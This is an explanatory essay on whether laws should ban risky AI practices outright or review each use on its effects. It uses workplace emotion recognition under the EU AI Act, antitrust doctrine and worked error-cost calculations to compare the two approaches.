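# Bright-line bans or case-by-case review for risky AI practices

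## The choice between banning a practice and reviewing each case

Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) deal with risky practices in two main ways. A ban makes a practice unlawful whether or not a particular use does harm, so an authority only has to prove that a company engaged in it. Under case-by-case review, the practice is generally lawful, and a court or regulator judges a particular use by its actual or likely effects. The European Union's AI Act uses both methods, and legislators elsewhere are debating which practices to ban and which to review case by case. The debate is much older in antitrust law, the law against cartels and monopolies, where American courts have moved business practices between outright illegality and case-by-case review for more than a century.

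### Three uses of emotion recognition at work

Emotion recognition is a convenient first example because its uses at work differ so much. The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) defines an emotion recognition system as an AI system that identifies or infers people's emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as measurements of their face, voice or movement.

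Suppose a legislature is considering three practices. A haulage firm puts a camera in each cab that measures how long the driver's eyes stay shut and sounds an alarm when the driver begins to nod off. An insurance office uses software to score each employee's enthusiasm in video meetings, and managers consider the scores when deciding on promotions. A research team wants to record the voices of volunteers from a company's staff to find out whether vocal changes are an early sign of depression.

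If the legislature bans employers and researchers from using AI to read a worker's inner state from the body, with no exceptions, then the mood score, the alarm in the cab and the depression study are all unlawful. The cases are short because an inspector only has to show that the system was running. The ban ends the mood score without anyone having to prove that it kept an employee from being promoted. It also removes the alarm and stops the depression study before it has produced evidence either way.

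A regulator would review the three separately. It would ask for crash figures with and without the cab camera, and whether the firm uses the recordings to discipline drivers. It would probably allow the camera, perhaps on condition that the firm deletes the footage. It would ask whether staff can really refuse to take part in the study, and who sees the results. The mood score is the hardest to review, because the regulator needs to know whether it tracks enthusiasm at all, whether it is lower for some groups of people, and whether it affected any promotion. The employer and the vendor hold most of that evidence, and the employee who missed the promotion has almost none of it.

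*Red Lines under EU AI Act*, by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, describes a case-by-case review in Hungary in 2022. The Hungarian data protection authority examined Budapest Bank's use of AI to analyse emotions in recorded voices under general data protection law. The authority required a separate balancing of interests for employees that took account of their subordinate position. It found several breaches and ordered the bank to stop analysing emotions. A ban would have led to the same result for the employees without the authority having to do the balancing.

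The EU statute follows neither of the two simple models. Article 5(1)(f), in force since February 2025, prohibits AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The cab camera does not need the safety exception, because recital 18 of the Act excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue from the definition of emotion recognition, and gives the monitoring of professional drivers and pilots as an example.

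The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, which do not bind courts, apply the exception for therapeutic and safety uses to devices that measure stress or boredom. An employer may use such a device only where stress or a lapse of concentration would pose a specific danger, for instance around dangerous machines or chemicals, and may not then use the data to judge the employee's work. The Commission also limits therapeutic use to certified medical devices and safety to the protection of life and health, so an employer cannot invoke the exception to prevent theft. General monitoring of stress remains unlawful, as do systems for detecting burnout or depression among staff.

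The ban clearly covers the mood score. The Commission interprets it as also covering software that tracks the emotional tone of a team's video calls, even if the aim is to prevent conflicts. A call centre may use the same technology to train an employee, provided that the results do not reach the personnel department and cannot affect promotion.

Whether the Act covers the research trial depends largely on who runs it and where. The Act does not apply to a system that a university develops and uses solely for scientific research. A company may also test a product freely before putting it on the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. For example, the Commission says that a city trying out facial recognition on volunteers in the streets during carnival must comply with the Act in full unless it uses a regulatory sandbox (a test environment under official supervision)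 or the Act's special procedure for real-world tests. The ban therefore probably does not cover the university's study of voices, but it may well cover a vendor's pilot of a depression detector in a working office.

Somebody has to look at individual cases even under a ban. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, says in *Prohibited practices* that applying Article 5 "requires a case-by-case assessment". This differs from case-by-case review because the official checks whether an AI system infers emotions from biometric data at a workplace, not whether it harmed anybody. The safety exception does bring back some review, since the Commission wants any excepted use to be strictly necessary and expects an inquiry into whether less intrusive means would do.

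The EU AI Act classifies emotion recognition that it does not ban as "high-risk". The provider (the party that puts a system on the market) and the deployer (the party that uses it) then have duties of risk management and human oversight, an approach closer to case-by-case review. The ban already applies, but according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), the EU has postponed the high-risk duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

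### The two errors, administrative cost and deterrence

Both methods make mistakes, which the literature describes in the language of criminal trials. A false conviction (a false positive or Type I error) means condemning a harmless or beneficial use. If the cab camera prevents crashes and does little else, a flat ban that removes it is a false conviction. A false acquittal (a false negative or Type II error) means allowing a harmful use. An example would be a review that clears the mood score because the employee could not get the vendor's data.

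Bans and case-by-case reviews can each produce both false convictions and false acquittals. A regulator reviewing a useful product may misread its accuracy figures and forbid it. The EU ban lets some harmful uses through because it covers only biometric data. It applies to software that infers an employee's mood from typing rhythm, but not to software that infers the same mood from the text of emails. Error cost is the total loss from both kinds of mistake, taking into account how often each happens and how much damage it does.

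Administrative cost is what regulators, courts and firms spend on writing a rule, applying it and complying with it. Review is expensive because each case needs evidence about effects and usually experts to interpret it. Bans are cheaper to apply, but the Commission still needed about ten pages of guidelines to explain the emotion recognition ban alone. Officials also have to check for violations. The Danish agency for digital government announced in *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, 2026) that it had completed its first inspections for banned AI practices, more than a year and a half after the bans took effect.

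Most of a rule's effects, good and bad, come from deterrence, which is how the rule changes what people do before anyone brings a case. Fines for banned practices under the EU AI Act go up to €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, and an insurance office that learns of this will probably drop its mood score without being told to. Under case-by-case review, the same office might go ahead with the score and wait to see whether anybody complains. But deterrence can also lead people to give up harmless conduct. The Future of Privacy Forum observes that the line between emotions and signs of pain or fatigue is thin, and that the Commission has not separated mood from emotion. A manufacturer of cab cameras that is unsure which side of the line its product falls on may withdraw it from Europe, and the loss would not appear in enforcement statistics.

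### Rules and standards

Lawyers discuss much the same choice as one between rules and standards. *Conceptual Frameworks to Guide When to Replace Competition Law with Rules* (Yoo, 2024), a policy brief by University of Pennsylvania law professor Christopher Yoo, gives the usual illustration. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule because it specifies in advance which fact decides the case. The duty to drive with reasonable care is a standard, which states an objective and leaves the judge to consider anything relevant to it.

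Every rule covers too much and too little because it uses a proxy for the harm it is meant to prevent. Danger on the road is hard to measure, so legislators limit speed, which is easy to measure and usually goes with danger. But a driver doing 60 on an empty, dry motorway breaks the limit without endangering anyone, while one doing 54 in thick fog obeys it despite the danger. Yoo's example is the voting age, which excludes some 17-year-olds who are no different from many 18-year-olds who can vote. The EU ban in Article 5(1)(f) uses biometric data and the workplace as proxies, so it stops a call centre from tracking its employees' anger but not the anger of the customers they are talking to.

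A standard can in principle fit each case exactly, but how well it fits in practice depends on the person applying it. Yoo cites an argument by the legal economist Louis Kaplow that a simple standard may fit worse than a detailed rule. A rule takes more work to draft, because the drafters need to know a good deal about the conduct, while a standard takes more work to apply. Drafting a rule is therefore more worthwhile when authorities will apply it often. It is less worthwhile when the conduct varies widely or the technology keeps changing, because the rule is then harder to write and soon needs rewriting. For AI at work, the variety of uses and the pace of change favor a standard, but a regulator would face the same question thousands of times about office software that thousands of employers install, which favors a rule.

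A ban usually takes the form of a rule and review the form of a standard, but a ban can also depend on a standard. The EU AI Act, for example, prohibits manipulative AI only where significant harm has occurred or is reasonably likely, so an official applying the ban has to make many of the same judgments as in a case-by-case review.

### What antitrust law offers as a comparison

The Sherman Act of 1890, the basic antitrust statute of the United States, outlaws every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade" but does not define the phrase. Taken literally, it would outlaw ordinary commerce, since a café that agrees to buy all its bread from one baker has restrained its trade with the others. The Supreme Court ruled in 1911 that the Act forbids only unreasonable restraints. Judges use two methods to decide which restraints are unreasonable.

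By default, antitrust courts review a practice case by case, under the rule of reason. They consider all the circumstances and weigh the harm to competition against the benefits. For example, a television manufacturer might give each dealer an exclusive territory. Its dealers would no longer compete with one another, but they might find it worth paying for showrooms and trained staff, and the brand might compete harder against other brands. A court needs evidence about the particular market to tell which effect is larger.

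The per se rule is antitrust law's form of a ban. Under it, proving that a firm engaged in the practice is enough to prove a violation. If two rival paving firms agree on the prices they will bid, they are liable even if they can show that the prices were fair.

Courts reserve the per se rule for restraints that they can confidently expect to fail a full review under the rule of reason "in all or almost all instances". Yoo takes two further conditions from *Leegin*, the 2007 Supreme Court decision that supplies this wording. Courts must already have considerable experience with the type of restraint, and they should hesitate to apply the per se rule where the restraint's economic impact is not immediately obvious. A per se rule is therefore a prediction of what courts would find under the rule of reason. Courts accept a few false convictions because giving every case a full trial would cost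 more than it was worth.

The test is useful outside antitrust because it requires a regulator to define the category exactly. A regulator might expect mood scores used in promotions to fail review almost every time. It could hardly expect the same of all AI that reads a worker's condition from the body, since the cab camera is an obvious exception. The EU Act narrows the category by excluding fatigue from the definition. It is doubtful that its drafters had the experience an American court would demand. Recital 44 cites "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of emotion recognition, which is evidence about the technology in general and not a record of decided cases.

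Yoo takes a side in his brief, which he wrote for the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University. He concludes that the EU's Digital Markets Act replaces case-by-case review with rules where review works better. One can use the test without accepting that conclusion.

The antitrust record is informative for three reasons. The courts applied one statute throughout, so differences in treatment do not come from differences in wording. They applied it to many practices, from price-fixing to exclusive territories. And when they changed their minds, as they did over minimum resale prices in *Leegin*, they published reasons that later readers can check against what happened next. The record is still not a controlled experiment, because the judges and the economics they relied on changed over the century. A move from ban to review, or back, may reflect either change more than any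 new fact about the practice.

### Two limits of the comparison

Antitrust deals with one kind of harm, harm to competition, which shows up in prices, output and quality. Lawyers dispute how to define and measure it, but a court can at least weigh a gain in efficiency against a rise in price. AI law also protects rights that many people refuse to weigh against economic gains. The European Parliament and Council justify the Act's prohibitions in recital 28 by appealing to human dignity, equality, privacy and other fundamental rights. Somebody who believes an employer has no business reading employees' feelings will not agree that banning an accurate and profitable mood score is a false conviction, because they consider the intrusion itself wrong, however profitable it is.

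Margot Kaminski of Colorado Law School raises a related difficulty with review in *Regulating the Risks of AI*. She argues that risk regulation works best on problems that are easy to quantify, and that it usually assumes people will use the technology and so tries to fix it. A regulator who weighs costs and benefits may leave out whatever is hard to quantify. Error cost is therefore still a sound way to compare bans and review when the dispute is about facts, such as whether emotion recognition is accurate, but only a partial one when the dispute is about rights. Recital 44 objects both that the systems are unreliable and that they are intrusive in a relationship of unequal power. Better technology could weaken the first objection, but it would not make the power of employer and employee more equal.

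The other limit concerns who decides. In antitrust, courts reclassify a practice while deciding a lawsuit, with evidence before them and a duty to give reasons. Bans on AI practices mostly come from legislatures, which may act before there is any experience of the practice and need not explain themselves in the same way. They can also add bans quickly. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview now lists nine prohibited practices, one more than the original statute, and the addition takes effect in December 2026. In California, bill AB 1883 would forbid employers to use AI to infer their staff's emotions, according to *California targets AI emotion recognition in the workplace* (Rosanes, 2026). *California moves to bar AI emotion-reading tools at work* (Santiago, 2026) describes the ban as also covering the collection of neural data. Judges can narrow such a ban by interpreting its wording.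 But if experience showed that most of the uses it covers were harmless, they could not simply move the practice to case-by-case review, as the Supreme Court did in *Leegin*. The legislature would ordinarily have to change the law.

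## How to calculate which approach costs less

When a dispute over an AI practice is about facts, a legislator can compare a ban with case-by-case review by adding up the costs of each. Frank Easterbrook (1984), in *The Limits of Antitrust*, argued that a legal system should minimise the total of three costs: harmful practices that escape condemnation, good practices that courts condemn or that firms give up out of caution, and the running of the system itself. A saving on one can justify an increase in another. As Easterbrook points out, nobody holds a three-week trial over a parking ticket, although a long trial would presumably decide a few more tickets correctly.

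### The loss under each approach

Easterbrook described the calculation in words, but it is easy to write as a formula. Suppose a regulator has to decide what to do about one AI practice. Let *p* be the share of its uses that are harmful, *H* the harm from each harmful use, and *G* the benefit of each harmless use. If the regulator reviews uses one by one, each review costs *c*. Reviewers wrongly stop a share *a* of the harmless uses (false convictions) and wrongly clear a share *b* of the harmful ones (false acquittals).

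The yardstick is an ideal world in which every harmful use stops, every harmless use goes ahead, and nobody pays to find out which is which. Compared with that, the expected loss per use is:

- *pH* if the law permits everything, because every harmful use continues;
- (1 − *p*)*G* under a ban, because every harmless use stops;
- *pbH* + (1 − *p*)*aG* + *c* under review, because some harmful uses continue, some harmless ones stop, and every use needs a review.

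The formula for the ban assumes that everyone obeys it, which an agency with a limited enforcement budget cannot guarantee.

In this invented example, a harmful use costs its victims €10,000 and a harmless one brings a benefit of €5,000, so *H* = 10 and *G* = 5 in thousands of euros. A review costs €500 (*c* = 0.5). Reviewers stop one in ten harmless uses (*a* = 0.1) and clear three in ten harmful ones (*b* = 0.3). The second rate is higher because, as with the mood score, the employer and the vendor hold most of the evidence.

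| Share of uses that are harmful | Loss if permitted | Loss under review | Loss under a ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.50 | 1.13 | 4.75 |
| 30% | 3.00 | 1.75 | 3.50 |
| 95% | 9.50 | 3.38 | 0.25 |

To find where review becomes cheaper than permission, set the two losses equal:

*pH* = *pbH* + (1 − *p*)*aG* + *c*

Collecting the terms in *p* gives

*p* = (*aG* + *c*) / [(1 − *b*)*H* + *aG*] = (0.5 + 0.5) / (7 + 0.5) = 13.3%

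The point where a ban becomes cheaper than review comes from the same step:

*pbH* + (1 − *p*)*aG* + *c* = (1 − *p*)*G*

*p* = [(1 − *a*)*G* − *c*] / [*bH* + (1 − *a*)*G*] = (4.5 − 0.5) / (3 + 4.5) = 53.3%

On these figures, permission produces the smallest loss when fewer than about 13 per cent of uses are harmful, review does between 13 and 53 per cent, and a ban does above that. Courts reserve the per se rule for the situation in the bottom row of the table. In that row, most of the loss under review comes from harmful uses that review fails to catch, which is one of Easterbrook's reasons for not judging such practices one at a time.

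The thresholds depend heavily on the size of the harm. If a harmful use costs €100,000 instead of €10,000, and everything else stays the same, review becomes worthwhile when about 1.4 per cent of uses are harmful (1 / 70.5). A ban becomes worthwhile at about 12 per cent (4 / 34.5), so a legislator can reasonably ban a practice even if seven out of eight uses are harmless.

Review can also be too expensive or too inaccurate to be worth having at all. Without it, the regulator would switch from permission to a ban at the point where the two lose the same amount, *p* = *G* / (*G* + *H*), which is one third in the first example. Review helps most at that point, and it helps there only if

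*c* < (1 − *a* − *b*) × *GH* / (*G* + *H*)

The right-hand side comes to 2 in the first example. If a review cost more than €2,000, the regulator should either permit the practice or ban it, without reviewing individual cases. It should also skip reviews, even free ones, when the two error rates add up to 1, because reviewers then do no better than chance.

### Counting mistakes and weighing them

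Easterbrook did this calculation for tying, where a seller supplies one product only to customers who also take another. He calculated that if 5 per cent of tying arrangements are harmful and courts err 10 per cent of the time, they will condemn about twice as many beneficial arrangements as harmful ones. Out of 1,000 arrangements, courts would condemn 45 of the 50 harmful ones and 95 of the 950 beneficial ones. Easterbrook thought it better to change the presumption than to take this risk. He suspected the real error rate was higher, since appeal courts reversed 17.3 per cent of civil antitrust cases in 1983.

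The count alone does not show that the courts do more harm than good, because it leaves out how much harm each mistake does. With *H* at 10 and *G* at 5, catching the 45 harmful arrangements prevents a loss of 450 and condemning the 95 good ones causes a loss of 475, so the courts would do slightly more harm than good even if trials were free. With *H* at 100, the same 45 convictions prevent a loss of 4,500, which far outweighs the 475 lost and the cost of the trials.

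Easterbrook had another reason to think that *H* is usually small in antitrust, besides his belief that competition eventually corrects monopolies that courts wrongly tolerate. A beneficial practice can lower the cost of every unit a firm sells, while a monopolistic one causes a loss only on the units that people stop buying. Suppose a firm makes 100 units for €10 each and sells them at that price. A practice that cuts its costs by 2 per cent saves €20. If a practice instead lets it raise the price to €11 and ten customers stop buying, society loses about €5, because those ten valued the product at an average of only 50 cents more than it cost to make. The other 90 customers pay €90 more in total, but Easterbrook doesn't count this as a loss because the firm receives it. He also leaves out the money that firms may spend on winning and keeping a monopoly, which he concedes could make the total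 loss much larger.

This way of counting matters a great deal for AI at work. If an employee loses a promotion because of a faulty mood score, a colleague usually gets it instead, so most of the damage is a transfer from one to the other. A legislator who cares who bears the loss has to add the transfer back into *H*, which makes the case for a ban much stronger.

### Drawing the category

The choice of category can matter more than the choice between a ban and review. For example, 100 uses of AI that read a worker's condition from the body might consist of 60 mood scores, 54 of them harmful, and 40 cab cameras, 2 of them harmful. With *H* at 10 and *G* at 5, the 56 per cent of uses that are harmful is just enough to justify a ban on the whole category, which loses 220, while review loses 240. But a law that bans the mood scores and permits the cameras loses only 50, which is 30 for the six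 harmless mood scores and 20 for the two harmful cameras.

A ban can draw such distinctions in detail. Kaplow (1997), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, gives the example of tax codes, which distinguish far more finely than a jury would if simply asked what a taxpayer ought to pay. But each distinction costs money to draft, and firms have to learn it.

Some distinctions also make a rule much harder to apply. Abraham Wickelgren (2024), in *A Framework for Understanding When Simple Rules Make Sense*, imagines a law that forbids any company in the Standard & Poor's 500 index to buy another listed company worth $1 billion or more. The law would be clear, but it would stop mergers between makers of complementary products, which often lower prices. Limiting it to companies that sell substitutes would serve its purpose better, but the law would lose most of its simplicity, because economists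 in antitrust cases spend a great deal of time and money arguing over whether products are substitutes. A legislator can easily separate cab cameras from mood scores because an inspector can see which is which, but separating accurate mood scores from inaccurate ones would be harder.

### How deterrence changes the sum

So far *p* has been fixed, but it depends partly on the law. If 30 of 100 uses are harmful, *H* is again 10, and review deters nobody, review loses 175 in total. If firms instead drop half of the harmful uses and a tenth of the harmless ones for fear of a fine, reviewers see 15 harmful and 63 harmless uses, and *p* falls from 30 to 19 per cent. The total loss falls to 150.5, including 35 for the seven harmless uses that firms gave up. But if firms give up a fifth of the harmless uses, the total loss is 178.5, slightly more than with no deterrence.

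If reviews deterred enough harmful uses to push *p* below 13 per cent, permission would look cheapest to a regulator who measured *p* only among the uses still on the market. But many of the harmful uses would come back as soon as the reviews stopped.

How well a law deters depends on whether firms can predict the verdict, and Wickelgren's model quantifies this. Suppose a firm and a court each judge correctly 70 per cent of the time whether a use is harmful. They agree 58 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), so a firm faces a 42 per cent chance of a fine if it believes its use is harmless and a 58 per cent chance if it believes its use is harmful. If the fine is €100,000, the law has the intended effect only on firms that expect to gain between €42,000 and €58,000 from the use. Firms that expect to gain less give up even uses they believe are harmless, and firms that expect to gain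 more go ahead even with uses they believe are harmful.

A simple proxy, such as whether the software takes biometric data, is easier to predict. If firm and court each read the proxy correctly 95 per cent of the time, the range widens to between €9,500 and €90,500. But obeying a proxy is useful only if the proxy corresponds to actual harm. In this example, it must correspond more than 72 per cent of the time for a firm that follows it to avoid harm more reliably than a firm that trusts its own judgement. Wickelgren thinks speed limits meet both conditions, since every car has an accurate speedometer and most drivers are poor judges of their own safety. He doubts that simple proxies can meet them in antitrust.

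Uncertainty can also make people too careful. Kaplow notes that doctors, for example, may practise overly defensive medicine because a little more care could spare them a large damages award. He adds that a court's fine distinctions influence conduct only if people can foresee them. A very accurate review after the event may therefore be a poor deterrent if firms cannot predict its outcome.

### The cost of writing the rule

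The formula omits the cost of drafting a ban. Yoo took the point that rules are expensive to draft and cheap to apply from Ehrlich and Posner's *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking* (1974) and Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). If drafting costs *D* and the ban covers *N* uses, drafting adds *D*/*N* to the loss per use.

Suppose the legislature spends €400,000 on studies and hearings to draft a ban. If the practice has only 100 uses, drafting adds €4,000 to the loss on each, so review is cheaper than a ban even if every use is harmful (€3,500 against €4,000 per use). If an office program has 10,000 uses, drafting adds €40 to the loss on each and hardly matters.

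The calculation should use how often people engage in the practice, which may be very different from how often it reaches a court. Kaplow compares the fluids that dry cleaners throw away with chemicals that hardly anyone handles. Thousands of small dry cleaners cannot each investigate what their waste does to the water supply, so it makes sense to tell them in advance how to dispose of it. A rule for a rare chemical may never be needed. A rule clear enough for many people to follow easily may lead to few lawsuits, so finding hardly any violations of an AI ban does not show that the ban was a waste of effort.

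Review also becomes cheaper over time, because decided cases guide later ones. Kaplow describes precedent as the partial conversion of a standard into a rule, but he doubts that this justifies waiting for cases. Firms have no guidance until a court decides, and regulators would often learn more from a study commissioned at the start than from the few disputes that happen to arise.

### Whether anyone has the numbers

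Eric Posner (1997), in *Standards, Rules, and Social Norms*, objects that a legislature needs an enormous amount of information for this calculation. Hearings thorough enough to supply all the numbers would also show it what the rule should say, so it might as well enact the rule. If it holds smaller hearings only to choose between a rule and a standard, it first has to decide whether those hearings are worth their cost, which takes another calculation of the same kind, and so on without end. Posner observes that real legislatures do very little of this and mostly copy earlier laws. He accepts that a model can usefully draw attention to what matters even if nobody can measure it precisely.

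His objection is weaker when the same approach costs least over a wide range of *p*. With *H* at 10, review costs least when *p* is anywhere between 13 and 53 per cent, so a rough guess at *p* will often do. But the objection is serious when nobody knows how large the harm is. If one use in eight is harmful, permission costs least when *H* is 10, and a ban costs least when *H* is 100. A legislator who cannot say which figure is nearer the truth cannot use the formula to choose an approach, or even to decide which extreme to avoid.

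### Kaivanto's model of AI governance

The formula also treats the two error rates as fixed, but reviewers can lower one by raising the other. If they require less evidence of harm before they stop a system, they clear fewer harmful systems but stop more harmless ones. In *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (2025), the economist Kim Kaivanto builds a model of AI governance around this trade-off, using signal detection theory, the statistics of making decisions from noisy evidence.

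Suppose a test gives each AI system a score. Harmful systems score higher on average than harmless ones, but each group's scores form a bell curve of the same width, and the two curves overlap. The regulator picks a cut-off and stops every system that scores above it. Kaivanto measures how well the evidence separates the two groups by *d′* ("d prime"), the difference between their average scores divided by the standard deviation they share. When *d′* is 2, a randomly chosen harmful system outscores a randomly chosen harmless one 92 per cent of the time. When *d′* is 0.2, it does so 56 per cent of the time, which is little better than a coin toss.

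Where the cut-off should be depends on the error-cost ratio. In the notation used above, it is

*R* = (1 − *p*)*G* / *pH*

This is the loss under a ban divided by the loss under permission. (Kaivanto assigns a cost to each of the four possible outcomes, including the correct ones, so *G* and *H* stand for the extra cost of getting a case wrong.) The lower the ratio, the more a false acquittal costs relative to a false conviction, and the lower the cut-off should be. If harmless systems score 0 on average and the standard deviation is 1, the best cut-off is

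ln(*R*) / *d′* + *d′* / 2

For example, if 30 per cent of systems are harmful, *G* is 5, *d′* is 1 and *H* is 10, the ratio is 1.17 and the best cut-off is 0.65. The regulator then stops 26 per cent of the harmless systems and clears 36 per cent of the harmful ones. If *H* is 100 instead, the ratio falls to 0.12 and the cut-off to −1.65, and the regulator stops 95 per cent of the harmless systems and clears fewer than 1 per cent of the harmful ones. Scientists, by contrast, conventionally limit false positives to 5 per cent whatever the stakes. The precautionary principle holds that governments should not wait for full scientific certainty before acting against serious threats. Kaivanto sees it as a way to correct the mismatch between scientific convention and the needs of policy.

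The earlier results change if reviewers can adjust their cut-off. Error rates of 10 and 30 per cent correspond to a *d′* of about 1.8. With *H* at 100 and one use in eight harmful, those fixed rates gave a ban a slightly lower loss than review, 4.4 against 4.7. With the same evidence and a lower cut-off, reviewers could clear only 7 per cent of the harmful uses while stopping 37 per cent of the harmless ones, and the loss from review would fall to about 3.0. Part of the apparent advantage of a ban came from assuming that reviewers would be no stricter when the harm was ten times greater.

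Kaivanto sorts the results into three zones. In the red zone, the ratio is so low that practically any score would lie above the cut-off. The regulator should intervene without waiting for another study, which would almost certainly not change the decision. In the green zone, the ratio is so high that practically no score would justify stopping the system, so the regulator should let it go ahead. In the amber zone between them, evidence can still change the decision, and Kaivanto advises the regulator to wait and monitor.

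The borders depend on *d′* and on what chance of a surprising result the regulator will tolerate. Poorer evidence narrows the amber zone. With *H* at 100 and *d′* at 1, the regulator in the example still lets through one harmless system in twenty. If *d′* is only 0.2, the best cut-off drops to more than ten standard deviations below the harmless average, which is well inside the red zone.

When *d′* is zero, the evidence is worthless and the amber zone disappears. Any ratio below 1 leads to intervention and any ratio above 1 to permission. With *H* at 10 and *G* at 5, the switch comes when one third of systems are harmful, which is also where a regulator without any review would move from permission to a ban. Kaivanto uses this result to explain polarisation. People who no longer trust research on AI risk behave as if *d′* were zero and rely only on their own view of the costs. If two groups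 disagree slightly about the ratio, one can then demand a complete stop and the other complete freedom.

The amber zone resembles case-by-case review, but the cut-off formula leaves out the cost of collecting evidence, so some practices fall into the zone even though reviewing them would cost more than it saved. Kaivanto also insists that a regulator can estimate the ratio only for a specific intervention, because the calculation must include the harm the intervention itself does. When governments phased out ozone-depleting chemicals, for instance, industry turned to substitutes, some of which proved toxic in animal tests. A legislator who bans an AI tool should likewise ask what employers will use in its place.

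The model gives a rationale for regulatory sandboxes. A trial limited in size and time also limits the damage a mistake can do, which keeps the ratio away from the extremes while the regulator gathers better evidence. Kaivanto does not think this works for general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots and AI assistants. Their possible uses, good and bad, are so open-ended that nobody can list the costs the ratio requires. The simpler formula has the same problem, and suits a practice such as scoring employees' moods better than a technology.

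### Values that people refuse to trade

This calculation assumes that the regulator can express harms and benefits on one scale. Kaivanto points out that some people hold protected values, which they will not give up even slightly for any amount of compensation. Someone who considers nature sacred, for example, will not accept the extinction of a single species for any economic gain.

Treating a value as protected makes its term in the formula infinite. If *H* is infinite, permission is infinitely bad as long as any use is harmful, and so is review as long as reviewers ever miss a harmful use. The formula then favors a ban, whatever the values of *p*, *G* and *d′*. Treating the freedom to innovate as a protected value makes *G* infinite, and the formula then favors permission just as automatically.

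Kaivanto finds both attitudes in the debate over precaution and innovation. Brent Blackwelder, the president of Friends of the Earth, told a US Senate committee in 2002 that governments should prevent activities that risk significant damage until scientists show that the damage will not occur. The Information Technology & Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, argued in 2019 that speculative concerns should not hold back the concrete benefits of AI. Because Kaivanto treats all costs as finite, he can reconcile only the weaker versions of the two principles, which allow trade-offs. He concedes that even for these, interest groups will fight over which numbers to use.

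Replacing the infinite cost with a very large number would misrepresent what such people believe, because a large enough benefit would still outweigh that number. A legislator who objects to the mood score on principle will ban it whatever the figures, but can still compare costs to decide about the cab camera, because the camera does not read feelings.

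## The case for reviewing each use on its effects

A legislator choosing between a ban and case-by-case review needs some idea of how often a practice does harm, and nobody knows this when the practice is new. Supporters of review argue that a legal system finds out by judging individual uses. Geoffrey Manne makes this argument about antitrust law in *The Rule of Reason as a Discovery Procedure* (2021). He founded the International Center for Law & Economics, an American research organisation that now applies similar reasoning to AI.

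### How review finds harmful practices

A legislature that bans a practice has to judge the whole category, including uses nobody has tried yet. A court only has to decide whether one firm's conduct did harm in one market, which takes far less information. Manne thinks this is probably why Congress left the Sherman Act vague. Senator Sherman said that lawmakers could only declare general principles and that courts would have to draw the line in each case.

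In Manne's account, a firm first assesses its own practice and goes ahead if it thinks the practice is harmless. Anyone who disagrees can sue. The firm then explains in its defence what the practice is for, and the court may learn only then that it has a benefit. Other firms and enforcers take note of the ruling. After many rulings in different settings, judges may find that one kind of conduct almost always does harm, and they can then condemn it without a full inquiry. This process gives courts the experience that the Supreme Court expects them to have before they apply a per se rule.

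A regulator could learn about mood scores in the same way. Suppose it hears cases against an insurer, a call centre and a hospital. If the scores prove worthless in all three, it has some evidence for a ban. If they help to train new call-centre staff and do harm only when managers use them to decide promotions, it knows which use to restrict. A ban at the outset would have prevented the uses that provided this evidence.

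How long the learning takes depends on how sure the regulator wants to be. If exactly 90 per cent of uses were harmful, 29 cases in a row would all be harmful slightly less than 5 per cent of the time. A regulator therefore needs about 29 findings of harm in a row to be reasonably sure that the share is above 90 per cent, which is one reading of the Supreme Court's "all or almost all". In the first example of the error-cost calculation, a ban became better than review at 53 per cent, and five findings in a row would be enough to be reasonably sure that the share is above that level. Both figures assume a random sample and correct verdicts, so a real regulator would need more cases. Even so, the antitrust test requires much more experience than the error-cost calculation.

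Manne also objects to banning a practice because its harm is hard to prove in court. If plaintiffs cannot show harm even in individual cases, he doubts that a court can know the whole category is harmful. This is less convincing for AI, because some harms show up only across many decisions. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) describes the "impact ratio" that auditors must calculate under New York City's law on AI hiring tools. It is the rate at which a tool selects people of one race or gender, divided by the rate for the group it selects at the highest rate. If a tool picks 20 per cent of women and 30 per cent of men, the ratio for women is 0.67, but no single woman can show that she would otherwise have got an interview. A reviewer can use such figures when one employer has thousands of applicants, but if each employer has only a dozen, somebody must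 pool the data before the pattern appears.

Manne concedes that the choice depends on which error one believes is more common and more costly. He believes that even the rule of reason allows too much enforcement. Baker (2015) had already objected, in *Taking the Error Out of “Error Cost” Analysis*, that mistaken assumptions about markets and courts bias this kind of analysis towards non-intervention.

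### Why new practices look harmful

Supporters of review expect early bans to wrongly prohibit many practices, because people tend to misread what they do not know. Manne and Wright (2010), in *Innovation and the Limits of Antitrust*, observe that economists have usually first explained new business practices as attempts at monopoly, and that courts have been similarly hostile. They say economists almost always recognised later that the practices had benefits for competition, and the law sometimes followed.

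This means that a legislator's first estimate of the harmful share in the cost calculation is probably too high. A legislator might believe that 60 per cent of uses are harmful when the true figure is 40 per cent. With the figures from the first example, a ban would then seem to save €500 per use compared with review, but would actually cost €1,000 more per use.

Gregory Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future*, a January 2026 article in a Harvard law journal, describes the same pattern in the history of technology. The Catholic Church first welcomed the printing press as a "divine art" and later came to fear it. In 1901 Minnesota began to require licences for elevator operators in cities of more than 50,000 people. Such examples show that early fears can be wrong, but not how often. To work that out, one would also have to count the products that turned out worse than people first thought,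 such as asbestos and leaded petrol.

Using this history to defend review has another problem. The courts that misread new practices were deciding actual cases, with evidence in front of them. If judges share the legislators' bias, review will produce false convictions too, although each one initially stops one firm rather than a whole industry. Manne and Wright's *Innovation and the Limits of Antitrust* ends with five proposals for simple rules based on what economists already know, and does not conclude that courts should apply the rule of reason to most conduct.

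### AI practices under Yoo's conditions

If review is a way of learning, authorities should eventually learn enough to write a rule. Yoo's conditions for writing one are long experience of harm, uniform conduct and stable technology. He applied these conditions to a plan by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, for general rules on commercial surveillance and data security. He left open whether the agency had enough experience to justify such rules.

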